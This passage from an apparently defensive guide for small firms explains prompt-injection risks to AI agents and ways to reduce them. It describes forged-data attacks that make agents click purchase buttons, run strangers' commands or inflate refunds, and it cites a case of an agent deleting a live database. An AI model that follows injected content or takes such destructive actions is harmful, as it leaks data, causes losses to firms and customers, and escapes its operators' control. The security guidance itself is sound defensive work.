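Users can also avoid the "lethal trifecta" behind EchoLeak. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises them never to combine access to private data, exposure to strangers' content and a way to send data out in one system. The third is easy to overlook because even a request for a picture can send data out, as it did in EchoLeak. Users can also create the combination by accident when they connect tools from several suppliers, and then no single supplier can protect them.

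Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's, so it includes issuing a refund as well as leaking a file. An agent that needs all three properties should not run without supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions.

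The coffee-machine firm's mail assistant has all three abilities. It reads email from anyone, looks up orders, and sends replies. The firm can remove any one of them, but doing so makes the assistant less useful.

| What the firm removes | How the assistant then works | What the firm loses |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers' email | It reads messages only from known customers and suppliers | New enquiries wait for staff, and a criminal who takes over a customer's account can still get through |
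| Private data | It answers from the manuals, without the order system or old mail | It can't tell customers where their orders are |
| The power to act | It drafts replies and staff send them | Nobody gets an answer at night, and someone has to read every draft |

Suppose the assistant handles 40 emails a day, of which 10 need order details, and a person takes 30 seconds to check a draft. Checking those 10 takes 5 minutes a day, which came to £500 a year in the earlier calculation. Checking all 40 would cost £2,000 a year. To avoid most of that cost, the firm could use two assistants. One would answer questions about the manuals by itself, with no access to orders or old mail. The other would read orders but only write drafts for a person to check. Most customers would still get an immediate answer.

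A vendor could also limit the model's access to private data instead of removing it. Ordinary software, not the model, could look up the orders that belong to the sender's address, pass only those to the model, and allow a reply only to that address. An attacker who hid an instruction in a message would then have almost nothing to steal. The mail system would have to verify the sender's address, because senders can forge one, and the firm would still need a separate limit on refunds.

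The rule doesn't deal with rogue agents, and Meta says it doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta gives the example of a coding agent that can change live systems but reads only trusted material as an acceptable design. According to the published account, PocketOS's agent fits that description, and it still deleted the database. Removing private data doesn't make an assistant harmless either, because an injected instruction could still make it send a fraudulent message in the firm's name.

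### What suppliers' defences can and can't do

Suppliers try to stop injection before it reaches the customer. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes how Google collects known attacks, generates variations on them, and trains its Gemini model to ignore injected instructions. Google also uses filters and fixed rules that clean up links, require a user's confirmation for some actions and restrict which tools can follow one another. Gavish writes that injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". The article gives no attack success rates, so customers can't use it to compare Google with its rivals.

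Training can work well against familiar attacks. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, ran 935 instruction attacks from an existing benchmark against an agent based on GPT-5.2. Only 0.2% succeeded without any added defence. A determined attacker would probably succeed more often, because contestants in the Gray Swan competition revised their attacks until they worked, and nobody did this with the benchmark attacks.

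Filters are less reliable than their marketing suggests. In the same tests, Meta's filter Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 34.9% of the instruction attacks. Willison notes that vendors often claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

CaMeL, a research design, fixes the permitted actions before any model reads untrusted text. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to read an emailed complaint and refund the order it mentions. A planning model, which never sees the email, turns the request into fixed steps: read the email, find the order number, look up the order and issue the refund. Another model reads the email and extracts the order number, but it has no tools. If the email also contains an instruction to send out customer records, the assistant doesn't send them, because the plan has no such step and the model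 that read the instruction can't add one.

The planned steps still use information from the email, which might be false, so CaMeL can also label each value with its source and apply rules about where it may go. For instance, it can refuse to take a refund amount from a customer's email. Someone has to write those rules for every tool, which a firm without developers can't do for itself.

### Attacks that falsify facts

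Two papers from 2026 test attacks in which the agent carries out its user's task using false information, without needing to be told to do anything new. Both papers classify these attacks as indirect prompt injection, but the attacks work more like the altered page with the wrong bank account.

In agent data injection, which Choi and colleagues tested, an attacker forges the information an agent uses to identify where something came from. Software typically passes an email to a model as a record with labelled fields. The mail system fills in the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. The attacker writes a body that imitates the start of another record, so the model may read one email from a stranger as two, the second apparently from the firm's owner. An ordinary program wouldn't make this mistake, because it follows exact rules about where each field ends. Language models have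 no such rules, and the imitation often worked even when its punctuation was wrong.

In tests of this method on real products, a planted review made browser agents click "Buy Now" when they were trying to open more reviews. A comment with a forged author line got coding agents to run a stranger's command as if the project's maintainer had recommended it. ChatGPT's Atlas browser resisted the review attack because it gives each item on a page a random label that an attacker can't predict.

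In simulated office tasks, 49.1% of 108 such attacks succeeded against the same GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all the instruction attacks. Prompt Guard detected none of them. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) had already described the idea of injecting data without instructions. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic confirmed in July that the new attack was valid, but Choi had heard of no fix. There was no public report of criminals using it.

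*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls task tampering, in which someone with a legitimate part in a task tries to change its outcome. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the order record, which authorises $899.99. In the evidence, the buyer claims $1,074.99. The buyer can demand that amount, or present it as fact by citing a false policy or stating that the higher refund is already authorised.

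Across five models and 90 such cases, 17.0% of attacks succeeded without a defence. A filter that removes suspicious text cut the success rate to 2.4% for attacks that stated the attacker's goal, but only to 12.1% for false claims about the current situation, which look like ordinary evidence. Limits on which tools the agent could use barely helped, because the agent needs to be able to issue a refund to settle the dispute.

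The next table lists defences from the two papers. The attacks, tasks and models differed, so the two success rates in each row shouldn't be compared with each other.

| Defence | Forged data succeeded (Choi and colleagues) | Task tampering succeeded (Zhang and colleagues) | Ordinary tasks completed, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 17.0% | 86.5%; 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | Not tested | 10.4% | 98.5% |
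| Removing suspicious text | Not tested | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Random labels on data fields | 28.7% | Not tested | 83.3% |
| Rules for each tool (Progent) | 22.2% | 15.4% | 81.4%; 74.9% |
| CaMeL (its strictest version in Choi and colleagues' test) | 0% | 1.3% | 36.5%; 13.3% |

CaMeL was by far the safest, but it completed only between an eighth and a third of its tasks, which is too few for a useful assistant. The figures depend partly on the rules that researchers wrote for it, and a vendor's narrower product might complete more. The software also has to keep the labels at every step. In a less strict version of CaMeL, a programming error removed some of them, and 23.1% of the forged-data attacks succeeded.

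Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent should accept each important value only from a source entitled to set it. The coffee-machine firm could ask its vendor for a refund tool that takes only an order number. The order system would supply the amount, so no wording in the email could raise it. This wouldn't help if the customer lied about the damage itself, because the firm has to ask the customer about it, whether an agent or a human clerk handles the refund.

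### When human approval helps

Approval works when the person approving can see exactly what will happen and check it against something the attacker didn't write. Before a refund, the screen could show the customer's name, the amount paid and the amount to be refunded, all taken from the order system, so that a clerk could spot an inflated amount in seconds.

The products that Choi and colleagues attacked often gave users much less information. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation before clicking, but didn't show which button it would click or why. The coding agents displayed their commands and reasoning, but the reasoning relied on the forged comment, so a dangerous command looked like the maintainer's advice. A programmer could have discovered the forgery by opening the original page. Choi and colleagues object that such checks defeat the purpose of using an agent. That is true when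 an agent runs 200 commands a day, but not when a firm issues three refunds a day.

A second AI model doesn't necessarily make approval easier. Choi and colleagues tested one that checks whether each action fits the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 forged-data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the forged data as the reason for only one of those referrals, and its explanations for the other 13 could have led the reviewer to check the wrong thing.

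*Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that human vigilance matters more than technical barriers when agents are more capable. The forged-data results cast doubt on this, because even a vigilant person can't detect what the screen doesn't show. Approval also comes too late to prevent some harms. OpenAI's guide notes that by the time a person approves an outgoing message, the agent may already have read sensitive records, which might leak by another route.

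Some products now ask for approval less often. Anthropic has made auto mode, which lets its coding agent take many actions without asking, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans (Willison, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*). Letting an agent act without asking can make a flaw more serious. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a click and make Claude for Chrome read a user's email, and it raised its severity rating from high to critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking" (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

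If staff have to approve everything, they will probably stop reading the requests. A small firm should therefore require staff approval only for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages containing customer records.

### Official advice for firms without security staff

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the closest thing to an international standard. Agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote it, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), so the British and Australian advice agrees. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. A firm of 12 can follow that without expertise, but it would have to give up a lot. The coffee-machine firm's mail assistant, for example, handles customer records, so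 on a strict reading it shouldn't run as an agent at all.

Many of the detailed recommendations, such as giving each agent a cryptographic identity and having specialists attack the system as an exercise, are out of reach for a small firm. The document directs most of these at developers and vendors, and suggests that customers refer to them when choosing a product. A small firm can realistically follow its advice to introduce agents gradually and to consider whether a simpler change, such as dropping a low-value process, would be enough.

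The NCSC's summary, reprinted by New Business, advises organisations to start small. DIGIT reports a useful test from the same advice: an agent isn't ready if its user can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. Other parts of the advice assume more knowledge. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* lists threat modelling, which means working out in advance how a system could fail or be misused. A small firm can do a basic version by asking what would happen if a stranger controlled each of its assistants for an hour.

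In August the NCSC added interim advice, which ICAEW says is also meant for small and medium organisations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and formal guidance will follow. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* highlights an emergency shutdown. For the coffee-machine firm, the shutdown procedure could be a single page explaining how to disconnect the assistant from the mailbox and cancel its access tokens, kept where staff can find it without using the assistant.

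OWASP's list for agents names ten kinds of risk, and both the joint guidance and OpenAI's guide refer readers to OWASP's work. The list helps a firm check whether it has overlooked something, but the owner still has to work out which risks apply and which to tackle first. An owner with no technical background would do better to start with the guide announced in NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance*. The New Zealand and Australian agencies wrote the guide with an Australian small-business association, and it includes a checklist for owners.

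The NCSC's David C advises that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

### Contracts, customer data and insurance

OpenAI's guide says that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome. If a vendor runs the service, the guide generally makes the vendor responsible for securing it and keeping different customers' data apart. The customer decides who can use the agent, which data it can reach and which actions need approval. This division suits OpenAI, which sells agents. Because the guide isn't a contract, a small firm has to check what its own contract says.

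Before signing, the firm can ask each vendor whether it keeps a record of what the assistant read and did, how quickly it will report a breach, whether it trains models on customers' mail, and how much it will pay if its own fault causes a loss. The firm can then compare the answers. If a contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, and the assistant costs £40 a month, the firm could recover at most £480 of the £5,000 that the leak in the earlier example cost.

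A small organisation that uses a vendor is still responsible for its customers' data. Under UK data protection law, the coffee-machine firm is normally the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, even if the vendor processes it. The firm must report a breach to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This applies whether a thief, an employee or an AI assistant sent out the records. The ICO has published a report on the data protection issues that agents raise, but states that the report isn't guidance or a formal regulatory expectation.

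Insurance may cover some of the cost. Small organisations can get free cyber insurance if they obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate in basic security, according to a UK government letter to business leaders. Whether a policy covers damage caused by an AI system depends on the policy's definitions and exclusions. A policy that covers unauthorised access by outsiders might pay when an injected email makes an AI assistant leak records, but not when the firm's own agent deletes a database using a valid token. A payment to a false bank account could fall under a different section, or under none, because the firm's own system made it. Before renewing the policy, the owner can ask the insurer to confirm in writing whether it covers each of these three cases.
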